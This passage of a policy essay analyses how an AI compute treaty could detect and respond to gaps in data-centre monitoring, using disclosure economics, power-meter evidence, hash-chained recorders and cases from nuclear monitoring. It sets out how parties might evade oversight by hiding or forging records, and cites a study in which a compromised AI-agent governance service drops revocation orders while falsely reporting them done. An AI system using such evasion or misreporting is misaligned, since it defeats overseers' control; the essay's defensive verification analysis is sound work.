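A party may skip the request for an explanation and ask for an inspection immediately, but 24 hours is still longer than the 7 hours a prohibited run takes. The 24 hours start only after the Council approves the inspection by consensus. Its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centers.

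Shortening the publication deadline does more to deter violations than to prevent them. A party that expects to be caught within a day has less reason to start, and an hourly deadline also gives it less time to invent records. But neither effect stops a government that has decided to accept the consequences.

People already on site could act sooner because they would not have to wait for publication, but they would need the power to stop the chips. The draft provides for inspectors at monitored data centers, and Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'.

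Automatic shutdown would be faster still. Koopmanschap and Barten list licensing systems built into a chip's own software among the existing proposals. For example, each license could last four hours, and the chip could renew it only after the witnesses had received a new checkpoint. If the party stopped publishing, 100,000 chips could perform at most 5.8×10^23 further operations before they stopped, which is less than a prohibited run. Scher and colleagues expect secure controls on chips to take another two to five years to develop. Such a system would be a serious burden for honest parties, since a broken network connection could stop a whole data center, and a rival would have a reason to break that connection.

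The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, sets its detection goals by the same reasoning. It estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of nuclear material into bomb parts, and aims to detect a diversion within a roughly similar period. The goal is one month for unused plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for natural or low-enriched uranium. An AI treaty could similarly set the shortest deadlines for the largest data centers.

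Even the IAEA's goals do not guarantee prevention. The IAEA estimates that a state that already has plutonium metal could convert it into weapon components in 7 to 10 days, well within the one-month detection goal. The aims of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement include both detection and deterrence through the risk of early detection.

The time available is much longer if the danger is a decisive lead over other countries rather than a single forbidden run. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind. If the country behind secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. Gan assumes that the supply of computing power doubles every six months even during the pause, so if the country resumed two years in, it would need 5.74 months. The other country's response window is this catch-up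 time minus the delay in putting a response into effect.

A shorter window requires more monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth once the window falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan's inputs are illustrative, not estimates of what either country could do. Still, a week for publication and inspection is short compared with a window of about 210 days, and the difference between a daily and an hourly deadline hardly matters.

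### If the records survive

A party might object that a publication gap only delays detection. If a sealed recorder keeps the records, inspectors will eventually read them and catch a party that trained a forbidden model, a few days later than they would have without the gap.

The larger the data center, the shorter the publication gap inspectors can tolerate. Suppose publication normally takes 1 hour, review 12 hours and response 24 hours, or 37 hours in total. A prohibited run takes 69 hours on 10,000 chips, so inspectors could normally stop it about halfway through, and they would still have enough time with a publication gap of up to 32 hours. On 1,000 chips, they could tolerate a gap of 27 days. On 100,000 chips, the run ends after 7 hours, so they would be too late even without a gap.

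The objection is therefore reasonable for small data centers. A short gap also makes little difference to prevention at very large ones, but only because inspectors could not have stopped the run anyway. A gap does the most damage at mid-sized data centers, where it can leave inspectors able only to punish a violation they could otherwise have stopped.

Punishment may not undo the harm. Scher and colleagues want to stop training before a dangerous model exists, because once one exists, governments would have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one. A gap also uses up part of the response window. In Gan's example, a one-day gap would use about 0.5% of a 210-day window, and a three-week gap would use 10%.

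The objection also depends on the records surviving, whatever they contain. A party that has just trained a forbidden model has a strong reason to get rid of them, unless missing hours count as violations under the treaty. Inspectors could therefore tolerate a publication gap of a day or more only if the records are held where the party cannot destroy them. Otherwise, they should count the hours against the much smaller allowance for recording gaps from the start, and restore them if the records turn up and pass verification.

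### What treaty proposals say about interruptions

The draft by Scher and colleagues requires continuous on-site verification of chip use in every cluster larger than 16 H100s. This may draw on inspectors, cameras, power measurements and the operator's own declarations. But the draft has no clause on outages and no deadline for operators to publish or hand over a log of what their chips did. Parties must update their register of chips every 90 days, but it covers the chips' location and type, not their use.

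Under the draft, if the technical body decides that its methods can't provide enough assurance, the party must power the chips off, and inspectors or other approved methods must continually confirm that they stay off. This rule could apply to a data center whose recorders have broken down. Applied strictly, it would make a tolerance for recording gaps unnecessary, because the chips would do no work while nobody could record it. However, the draft does not say how long an interruption must last before the rule applies or how quickly the party must act, and the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions. The draft also lists remote deactivation as an option, but the Executive Council would control it, and both countries must agree to the Council's decisions.

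Other proposals seem to give the problem little attention. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in eight proposals, including this draft, into categories. Five of the eight provide for reports on computing use and four for kill switches, but no category covers interrupted monitoring or late reports. Some of the proposals may still mention interruptions, because the categories are broad and the survey leaves out rules on disputes and penalties. Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring of known data centers to be sufficient because complete shutdown remains available as a last resort, but that only helps if someone orders the shutdown in time.

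MIRI's *Summary* of the report by Scher and Thiergart recommends that data centers log their chips' activity "for later auditing", but does not specify when the audits should happen. The MIRI draft requires a party to give 14 days' notice before it transfers chips to another site, but requires no notice before the party takes a monitoring system down for maintenance.

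## Telling a real outage from a claimed one

If a party can turn off its monitoring without notice, it can call any gap a breakdown. Inspectors can't test that claim from messages alone, but they can ask how often such breakdowns happen, what the party stood to gain from silence, and what the site's power meter read at the time. Economists have studied these gains since the 1980s, mostly for companies that keep bad news from investors.

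### Why silence can pay

Suppose inspectors would score a treaty party's data center records from 0 (a clear violation) to 100 (spotless), with every score equally likely. The party knows its score and can publish the records or stay silent. If nobody published, inspectors would assume the average, 50, so every party with a higher score would publish. The parties still silent would average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This continues until only a party with the worst score has no reason to publish, and inspectors treat silence as evidence of a violation. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published this argument in 1981. It holds if a party can prove any true claim about itself, according to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019).

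A party with a broken recorder can't prove that it has no records. Ronald Dye (1985) studied companies whose managers may have nothing to disclose, as did Jung and Kwon (1988) in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. Investors can't tell whether silent managers know nothing or know something bad, so some bad news stays hidden.

The amount depends on q, the chance of an honest outage. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, suppose every party that has records and scores below some threshold t stays silent. Silent parties with an honest outage average 1/2, and those that are hiding something average t/2. Inspectors therefore rate a silent party at

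[q × 1/2 + (1 − q) × t × t/2] / [q + (1 − q) × t]

A party that scores exactly t must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this rating equals t. Solving for t gives

t = √q / (1 + √q)

Parties are then silent a fraction √q of the time, and a share 1 − √q of the silences conceals something.

| Chance of an honest outage (q) | Scores that stay hidden | Time spent silent | Silences that conceal something |
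| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | Worst 17% | 20% | 80% |
| 1% | Worst 9% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.01% | Worst 1% | 1% | 99% |

Cutting the equipment's failure rate a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, reduces hiding only by a factor of nine. It also makes each remaining gap in the log more suspicious.

A party that conceals a record may not be hiding a violation. If only the worst 1% of records document violations and q is 1%, violators account for 10% of all silences. Another 80% come from parties hiding records that merely look bad, such as those of a failed project or a secret but permitted military job. The remaining 10% are honest outages by parties that broke no rule.

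### When the assumptions fail

Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that such models assume whatever a company discloses is true. But under a treaty, a party could also publish forged records on time.

In the calculation, the only penalty for silence is the low rating. If inspectors took a further 10 points off every silent party, the hidden share at q = 1% would fall from 9% to about 3%. Taking off 50 points would end concealment, but a party with a broken recorder would then rate as badly as the worst violator. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) assumes that companies still weigh costs against benefits when the law requires disclosure and penalizes those caught withholding, so the calculation would still be relevant under a legal duty to disclose.

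Investors might also assume the worst. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) describes an outcome in which they do, and no company with information withholds it. In that model, investors can see what a company spends on verifying its claims even when the verification fails, and companies with nothing to disclose end up with no surplus. A party with a broken recorder could make a similar sacrifice by switching off its chips until the recorder works, which would be expensive but visible to inspectors.

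Inspectors can also try to find out whether the records exist. Dye shows in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that companies withhold less as investors become more likely to learn whether there was anything to disclose. In the example with q = 1%, the hidden share falls from 9% to about 6% if inspectors learn whether the records exist for half of all silences, and to about 3% if they learn this for nine in ten.

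It is unsafe to assume that outages are unrelated to a party's conduct. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) examined US air monitoring that took place only every sixth day. Satellite data showed significantly worse air on unmonitored days, because local polluters held back on the days with monitoring. A party to an AI treaty could likewise save its forbidden work for planned maintenance, or start it when a recorder really breaks. An inspector who confirms that a recorder failed has therefore not ruled out a violation during the outage.

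### How often, when and where gaps occur

To estimate q, a treaty body needs a count of honest failures. It could get one by running the same model of recorder at a neutral site or by comparing parties that use the same equipment. A party's own history is a weaker guide, because the party could let its equipment fail often in the first year to make later gaps look normal.

The timing of gaps can reveal more than their frequency. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) studied monitors that US states run to show the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that their air meets its standards. The EPA typically lets a monitor miss up to 25% of its scheduled data each quarter. Data can be missing for innocent reasons, such as broken instruments, contaminated samples, maintenance, power cuts and staff shortages.

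One monitor, on a firehouse roof in Jersey City, stopped for 13 days in September 2013. During that time, a deliberate closure of bridge lanes caused huge traffic jams nearby. The gap was the monitor's longest since its installation a decade earlier, and the EPA blamed a malfunction. Mu and colleagues then looked at 21 pollution alerts the city issued between 2007 and 2014. The monitor delivered data on 88% of scheduled days on average, but that share was about 10 percentage points lower in the week around an alert and about 28 points lower on the day itself.

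Mu and colleagues tested whether chance could explain such a drop by giving the alerts random dates and repeating the calculation many times. They applied this test to 1,359 monitors. At the usual 5% cutoff, about 68 would look suspicious by chance alone, so they also corrected for the number of tests. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. Because the test doesn't use location, the clusters suggest that state or local governments helped cause the gaps.

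EPA officials offered the innocent explanation that agencies may take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for incoming pollution. Inspectors can therefore use timing to decide which gaps to investigate, but not to establish intent. A treaty could weaken this excuse by forbidding planned maintenance on sensitive days.

A treaty body would first have to list those days, such as the ones around chip deliveries or the end of large declared jobs. Suppose the listed days make up 10% of the year and a data center has eight gaps, four of them on listed days. If the gaps fell at random, four or more would land on listed days in 0.5% of cases. The body must settle the list before it sees the gaps, because someone who picks the events afterwards can make almost any set of dates seem significant.

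Simultaneous failures at several sites, like those at Russian nuclear-monitoring stations in August 2019, are harder to interpret. If three data centers each have a 0.5% chance of an outage on a given day and fail independently, all three fail on the same day about once in 22,000 years. So inspectors can be confident that the failures had a common cause, but that cause might be a storm, a faulty software update or a government order. If the sites share no power grid, network connection or software, an order becomes much more likely. A large power cut would also affect other customers, so inspectors could ask them about it.

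### Power draw during the gap

A power meter that outsiders trust can test a claim that the chips were off. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports that an idle H100 drew 72.5 watts and that one solving large systems of equations drew about 695 watts. A chip can also draw extra power without doing any work. In *The Model Parking Tax* (2026), an H100 drew 71.8 watts when idle and 121.7 watts once a program had opened a connection to it.

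At these rates, 1,000 chips draw about 72 kilowatts when idle and 695 when busy, not counting the rest of the data center. A reading near 700 contradicts a claim that the chips were idle. A reading of 122 could mean either 1,000 chips with idle programs or 80 busy chips and 920 idle ones. Idle programs are common. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) found sustained periods of them on all six chip types it covered, in both training and inference (running a finished model).

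*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation a trusted power meter cannot rule out, as a fraction of what the chips could do at full speed on the declared type of work. Using measurements from Nvidia's A100, an older chip than the H100, it puts the worst case at 1.16, so a meter alone may fail to rule out more than a full period of undeclared work. Extra checks, such as re-running the declared job, lowered the figure to 0.059. These are upper bounds, and a party might not be able to hide that much in practice.

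A party that claims a complete shutdown declares no work. For that case, the formula and measurements of Kimpson and colleagues put the share of chip-hours in doubt at up to about 26%, because an idle A100 drew anywhere from 63 to 96 watts. At a data center with 1,000 such chips, an "idle" power reading throughout a three-day gap would leave up to 19,000 chip-hours in doubt. Cutting power to the chips completely would remove this uncertainty, so an honest party with a broken recorder has good reason to do it.

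If the chips did keep running, a meter may also show what kind of work they did. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging data about once a second, which makes the power draw rise and fall regularly. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The data were simulated, though, and other programs that repeat at a similar pace can trigger the detector.

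The meter has to be installed before the gap. It also needs its own power supply and connection, because otherwise the fault that stops the recorder could stop the meter too. Inspectors can't count on getting the data elsewhere, since monitoring power through the grid requires the utility's cooperation, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, and a rival state may refuse it.

### Combining the evidence

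After a gap, inspectors can also examine the equipment that reportedly failed, provided the treaty requires the party to leave it sealed and in place. A burned-out power supply or a flooded room supports the party's account, though the damage could be deliberate. A recorder that works when an inspector switches it on counts against the party.

None of this evidence is conclusive by itself, but inspectors can use Bayes' rule to combine it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they think there is a 1% chance that a data center is doing forbidden work in a given week. They estimate that an honest data center has a day-long gap in its logs in 2% of weeks and a violating one in 50%.

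| Evidence | Likelihood if honest | Likelihood if violating | Chance of a violation so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | – | – | 1% |
| A day-long gap | 2% | 50% | 20% |
| Chips drew full power throughout | 60% | 95% | 29% |
| Recorder has no visible fault | 20% | 90% | 64% |

The odds of a violation start at 1 to 99. The gap is 25 times as likely if the party is violating, so the odds rise to 25 to 99, or a 20% chance. The power reading adds little because many honest operators would have kept working too. The inspection matters most. It raised the chance of a violation to 64%, but would have lowered it to 5% if it had found a real fault, a result this example makes eight times as likely for an honest party.

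The calculation assumes the three pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the party is honest. This isn't quite right, since a power surge that destroys a recorder could also shut down the chips. The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. An inspector who began at 0.1% would end at 15% on the same evidence. Rival states will seldom agree on a starting estimate, but they might agree in advance on how often each type of equipment fails. A treaty body should therefore report how much more likely each finding is under one explanation than the other, and let members apply their own starting estimates.

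### Repeated short gaps

A party could keep its gaps so short that each one looks innocent. Inspectors then have to judge the total. Suppose tests show that a recorder fails twice every 90 days on average, and that the failures are independent. The number of failures then follows a Poisson distribution, which gives these chances for an honest party:

| Gaps in 90 days | Chance of at least that many |
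| --- | --- |
| 4 | 14% |
| 6 | 1.7% |
| 8 | 0.11% |
| 9 | 0.02% |

A rule that flags eight or more gaps would wrongly flag an honest data center in about one of every 900 quarters. With 200 data centers under the treaty, that is roughly one false alarm a year, so a flag should lead to an inspection and not straight to a penalty.

A counting rule needs a period fixed in advance, because inspectors who check the total every day and can choose when to start counting will eventually find a bad stretch at any site. Kimpson and colleagues faced this problem when they extended their five-minute detector to a whole day. They tried both a counting rule and a running score that rises with each suspicious reading, falls otherwise, and triggers an alarm above 1,000. In theory, that threshold keeps the chance of any false alarm below 0.1%, however long the inspectors watch. The running score caught more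 hidden training runs than the counting rule, but it raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a hidden run, while the counting rule raised two.

In a treaty that lasts for years, long quiet periods can make the running score slow to flag a later run of gaps. Suppose it compares an honest rate of two gaps per 90 days with a suspicious rate of six. Each gap then triples the score, and each quiet quarter divides it by about 55. After four quarters without a gap, a party could have 20 gaps in quick succession before the 21st set off the alarm. Inspectors would have to restart the score regularly and accept more false alarms over the life of the treaty.

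Counting gaps also ignores their size. A party with 100,000 chips could have seven half-hour gaps per quarter without triggering the rule. Those gaps total 350,000 chip-hours, about half of a prohibited run under the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. The running total of unverified chip-hours is therefore still necessary.

### How long to wait before raising an alarm

If inspectors react to every late message, they will accuse many honest parties, but waiting gives a cheater more time. In *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026) had to set such a waiting time for a system that governs AI agents. A central service called the Provider registers the agents and decides which of them may contact each other. A compromised Provider could drop a request, such as an owner's order to revoke an agent,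 and report to the owner that it had carried out the order.

To catch this, Laws and colleagues compare the requests that reach the Provider with the changes that appear in its database. If a change hasn't appeared within a set interval, their monitor reports the request as suppressed. They assume that honest delays follow a log-normal distribution, in which most are short but a few are very long. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest delays that exceed the interval, so it falls as the interval grows. For a Provider on the US East Coast and a database on the West Coast, they chose 100 milliseconds, which they say effectively eliminates false alarms. In their experiment, the monitor detected every attack after a brief delay.

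The same method works for outages, though the times are much longer. Suppose half of all honest outages end within two hours, and the natural logarithm of their length has a standard deviation of 1. The next table shows what each waiting time would mean for a data center with 100,000 H100s.

| Waiting time | Honest outages that last longer | Possible computation in that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
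| 6 hours | 14% | 8.6×10^23 FLOP |
| 12 hours | 3.7% | 1.7×10^24 FLOP |
| 24 hours | 0.6% | 3.5×10^24 FLOP |
| 48 hours | 0.07% | 6.9×10^24 FLOP |

Under a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, inspectors who want to stop a run must act in less than 12 hours, but if they acted after 6, they would wrongly suspect one in seven real outages. A mistake is tolerable in Laws and colleagues' proposal because the operator only has to reinstall the Provider's software from a trusted copy. A false accusation between states would do far more harm. For the largest data centers, inspectors would do better to respond to every gap immediately with a mild step, such as a phone call and a check of the power meter, and save accusations for later.

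Laws and colleagues also tested audits, in which users send the Provider requests whose correct answers they already know. The audits work only if the Provider can't distinguish them from ordinary requests. A treaty body could test a claimed outage of a publishing server in the same way, by sending disguised requests from unrelated addresses. A broken server fails for everyone, so if these requests succeed while the inspectors' own requests fail, the party is selectively refusing the inspectors.

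### What backfill can show

Once its systems are running again, an honest party will want to clear itself by publishing the missing records. How much those records prove depends on where they were kept during the gap.

The best case is a sealed recorder that numbers its records, links them in a hash chain, and signs them with a key that never leaves the device. Suppose it writes one record an hour. The last record outsiders received before a three-day gap was number 5,000, and the first one after it is number 5,073. The party must then produce exactly 72 records. Each of these, and record 5,073, must contain the hash of the record before it. Outsiders already hold records 5,000 and 5,073, so the party can't remove, add or change a record between them without breaking the chain.

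The counter also shows how long the recorder was off. If the first record after the gap were number 5,011, the recorder would have written only 10 records in 72 hours, and the other 62 hours would count as a recording gap. Without a counter, the party could hand over the records that suit it and say the recorder was broken for the rest. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* analyzes a similar trick by hedge funds. Investors don't know when a fund began trading, so the fund can leave out its bad early months and pretend it started later.

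Even a perfect chain shows only what the recorder received. If someone disconnected half the chips from the recorder, the counter would keep rising and the hashes would still match. No such recorder is ready for use yet. According to Kimpson and colleagues, monitoring software on chips would need tamper-resistant ways to read out data and a way to prove to outsiders which software is running, and neither exists yet.

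Records that the party assembles afterwards are much weaker evidence, but inspectors can limit the time it has to invent them by requiring a checkpoint that covers the records as soon as the systems are back, before any discussion of their contents. Inspectors can then compare the records with evidence that the party doesn't control, such as hourly power readings and the receipts of customers who rented chips. These comparisons refute false records more easily than they confirm true ones. If the records describe 72 hours of continuous work and the meter shows 22 hours at idle power, the records are wrong. If the two agree, the records may be true, or the party may have written them to match meter readings that it could also see.

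## When international monitoring data stopped

Governments have already quarreled over missing monitoring data, as parties to an AI treaty might. In August 2019, Russian stations in the nuclear-test-ban network stopped sending data after an explosion. Iran began withholding surveillance recordings in 2021, and has kept inspectors out of most of its nuclear sites since Israel and the United States bombed some of them in 2025. In 2023, Russia stopped reporting to the United States on its long-range nuclear weapons, and the United States then stopped reporting to Russia. Because all of these cases involve rivals of the United States, they are better evidence about hostile governments withholding data than about ordinary breakdowns, which rarely make the news.

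### Russian stations after the Nyonoksa explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs a worldwide network that monitors for signs of nuclear tests. Its radionuclide stations draw air through a filter for 24 hours, wait up to a day for natural radioactivity on the filter to fade, and measure the remaining radioactivity for most of another day. Under the CTBTO's technical requirements, a station should report on each sample within three days and deliver data at least 95% of the time. It can be down for no more than seven days in a row and 15 days a year.

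On August 8, 2019, an explosion at a military test site near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed at least five people, according to RFE/RL's *Silence At Russian Nuclear-Monitoring Stations Fuel Fears Over Extent Of Deadly Blast* (2019). The two nearest monitoring stations, Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting on August 10, and Bilibino and Zalesovo stopped on August 13. Russian officials told the CTBTO they were having "communication and network issues", according to a Reuters report in The Fiji Times. TASS reported that on August 20 the CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, announced that Bilibino and a fifth station, Peleduy, were working again and "currently backfilling data". *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) puts the number of Russian radionuclide detectors in the network at seven, so most of them had been silent.

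The timing looked suspicious. Zerbo had published a simulation in which the explosion's plume reached Dubna and Kirov on August 10 and 11 and Zalesovo on August 13. Bilibino, in far eastern Siberia, was outside the map. Since a sample takes about three days to process, a station that stopped sending data on August 10 had probably sent full results only for air collected up to about August 8. Results for anything the plume left on the filters at Dubna and Kirov would have been due while those stations were sending no data.

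The number of failures was also odd. If seven detectors were each down 5% of the time and failed independently, four or more would be down together on about one day in 5,000. A broken shared communications link could have disabled several at once, but it is a less plausible explanation for stations that stopped three days apart. Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) criticizes the Russian authorities' vague explanation of the failures. Anne Pellegrino, an analyst at the James Martin Center in California, told DW that the stations had probably kept recording and that Russia had not passed on the results. That would make this a gap in publication rather than recording, but nobody outside Russia could check.

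Russia also offered a legal defense. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said handing over the data was "entirely voluntary for any country" and, according to VOA, that the accident was outside the CTBTO's mandate. The Kremlin said there was nothing to worry about (Reuters, *Kremlin says no cause for alarm after nuclear sensors go offline*, 2019). Its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, objected to the publication of the plume map (Russia Matters, *Russia in Review, Aug. 16-23, 2019*, 2019).

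Ryabkov's legal point was strong, and a CTBTO spokesperson told ABC News that he was right about data sharing. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, because several of the 44 countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Russia did have an agreement with the CTBTO about its stations, in force since December 2006 according to the CTBTO, but the 95% standard was a technical target that nobody could enforce. The explosion was also not a nuclear test. A party with a broken network doesn't need to argue that its reports are voluntary, but governments often add a legal defense to a factual one, so the legal argument proves little about why the data stopped.

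Dubna and Kirov were still not sending data after nine days, longer than the standard allows. Bilibino was down for about seven days, right at the limit. A station could therefore lose the week in which a plume passes overhead and still meet the standard for the year. An activity log with a similar allowance would have the same weakness.

The CTBTO supplies its data to member states, as Zerbo noted in a message that The Moscow Times (2019) reproduced, so the public can't judge how complete the backfill was. The stations' advantage over a computer log is that a laboratory can measure a filter again long after the air passed through it, provided the operator has kept the filter and not swapped it. But iodine-131, a common product of nuclear reactions, loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so only about 7% is left to measure after a month.

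Outsiders learned more about the accident from other sources. According to a University of Vienna (2019) page from August 26, fission products pointed to a reactor accident. In October, Thomas DiNanno of the US State Department told a United Nations committee that the cause was a nuclear reaction during the recovery of a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

Russia faced no formal penalty. Zerbo thanked its station operators for "excellent cooperation", and Russia went on building its part of the network. The CTBTO completed the last Russian station in August 2023. Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty that November but said it would keep the stations running. If the response in 2019 had been harsher, the CTBTO might have lost access to stations that no one else could replace.

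### Recordings that Iran kept

A nuclear deal signed in 2015 let the IAEA monitor parts of Iran's program that standard safeguards barely cover, such as the workshops that make centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. An Iranian law then ended the extra monitoring on February 23, 2021. Two days earlier, Iran and the IAEA had agreed in a joint statement, published by the IAEA, that "necessary verification and monitoring activities" would continue for up to three months.

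The equipment would continue recording, but Iran would hold the recordings and hand them over only if the United States lifted its sanctions within the three months. Otherwise, Iran's atomic energy organization said it would delete them forever, according to The Iran Primer. *IAEA says talks with Iran continue as monitoring deal set to expire* (Murphy, 2021) describes this as a black-box system, which diplomats said included real-time measurements of uranium enrichment. The Arms Control Association noted that Iran and the IAEA did not publish the annex listing the monitored activities, so other governments had to rely on those two parties to know what Iran was supposed to be recording.

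The two sides had agreed to this publication gap, and their agreement set a date for deleting the records but none for delivering them. They extended the arrangement by a month. It then lapsed, but the equipment kept running. In September 2021, Iran agreed to let inspectors service the cameras and replace their storage media. The used media stayed in Iran, sealed by both sides.

Keeping the only copy at the monitored site was risky even without any cheating. In June 2021, an attack that Iran blamed on Israel damaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj. The IAEA later found that one of its four cameras there had been destroyed and another badly damaged, and nobody could produce the destroyed camera's storage medium. Iran said it was investigating whether the saboteurs had used the cameras.

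In June 2022, some monitoring data went from being unpublished to not being recorded at all. The IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors criticized Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran responded by removing 27 cameras that it said it had allowed as a goodwill measure beyond its legal duties. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, warned that unless Iran reversed this within three or four weeks, the agency would lose the ability to reconstruct what had happened.

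Grossi was describing a loss of continuity of knowledge. Inspectors have this continuity as long as an unbroken series of observations, seals and recordings connects an earlier inventory to the present one. Suppose they count 1,000 centrifuges, lose sight of the workshop for a year, and then count 1,400. Iran may have made 400 machines and declared them all, or made 600 and hidden 200. If the cameras come back on after the second count, they can record only what Iran makes from then on. Every later total could therefore be 200 machines too low, unless inspectors find other evidence about the missing year.

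In September 2022, the IAEA warned that it would have great difficulty confirming Iran's centrifuge inventory even if Iran handed over everything recorded before June. Iran later allowed some cameras back but did not hand over the recordings. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, dated June 4, 2026, states that inspectors have had no access to the workshops since February 2021 and can give no information on how many centrifuges Iran has.

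Daily checkpoints sent to Vienna would have solved only part of this problem. The IAEA could have used them to check later whether anyone had altered the recordings. But it still couldn't have made Iran hand over the recordings, and no recordings would have existed for the period when the cameras were gone.

### Iran after the attacks of June 2025

Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on June 22. The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks began and withdrew its staff by the end of the month for their safety. The gap in monitoring therefore began with the inspectors' decision, before Iran's president signed a law on July 2 suspending cooperation with the agency.

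Iran's safeguards agreement required it to report to the IAEA on the damaged sites and their nuclear material "without delay", but did not specify a number of days. Inspectors would normally check highly enriched uranium every month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The IAEA estimates that when the attacks began, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. The agency had verified all but 8 kg of this. Grossi has said the stockpile would be enough for as many as ten bombs, but that this does not mean Iran has one.

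Cooperation briefly resumed. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025. In November, Grossi told the Board that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). On November 20, the Board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges. The same day, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

Iran blames the attacks for the disruption to monitoring. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and inconsistent with its security. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board in November that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), by the Iranian state outlet Press TV. Iran also worries about who might obtain the information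 it gives inspectors. The United States is offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program, and The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that military action has twice followed IAEA findings.

This explanation may well hold for bombed tunnels that inspectors cannot enter, but the IAEA lists 13 declared facilities that the 2025 attacks did not affect, and inspectors visited many of these in late 2025. Since the United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, Iran has admitted inspectors only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Attacks there in March and April damaged a structure about 350 meters from the reactor, yet an inspection went ahead in early June, so Iran could evidently arrange a visit to an attacked site when it wanted to.

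Just before the war, Iran announced a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there on the day the attacks began and had to cancel. Iran later said the plant had been attacked too, but the IAEA can't confirm this because it doesn't know exactly where the plant is. In February 2026, the agency offered to examine the plant's design information at an office in Tehran instead, which would have been possible even if the plant was damaged. By November, according to the Los Angeles Times, the IAEA still did not know the plant's location or whether it held nuclear material.

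An offer of this kind can help show whether a country is unable or unwilling to share information, but it can't show whether an unwilling country is hiding a violation. A country that expects another air raid has an honest reason not to reveal where its uranium is. A state that feared attacks on its data centers would have a similar reason to withhold records of their location and workload. The records would be easier to demand if they listed only an identifier for each data center and its location were kept in a separate file with tighter access.

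Satellite images have replaced little of the missing data. In February 2026 the IAEA reported that they showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. Such images can show activity, but not whether anyone moved the material.

In June 2026 the Board again found Iran in breach of its obligations. On September 9 it voted 23–3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Action there is unlikely, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China opposed the decision and can veto any resolution. At a Council meeting in October, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), Grossi asked for immediate access, but he did not get it.

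Neither side had changed its position by the end of November. On November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026). They argued that no state can suspend a safeguards agreement by itself and that the whole system would suffer if countries could choose which duties to keep (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*). Iran, Russia and China had said in a joint statement the day before that full inspections could resume only after the hostilities and threats ended and Iran had received credible guarantees against further attacks. On November 29, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand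 inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

The IAEA says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted uranium to a weapon, but it does not accuse Iran of doing so. This resembles the "suspected" label in the PeerReview system, since Iran could clear itself by answering, though an answer gets harder to verify the longer nobody monitors the material.

### The New START notifications

The New START treaty, in force from February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. Its protocol required the two countries to exchange detailed data on their forces twice a year and to report most changes, such as the transfer of a missile to another base, within five days. They had sent each other more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023. Each could also inspect the other's forces up to 18 times a year.

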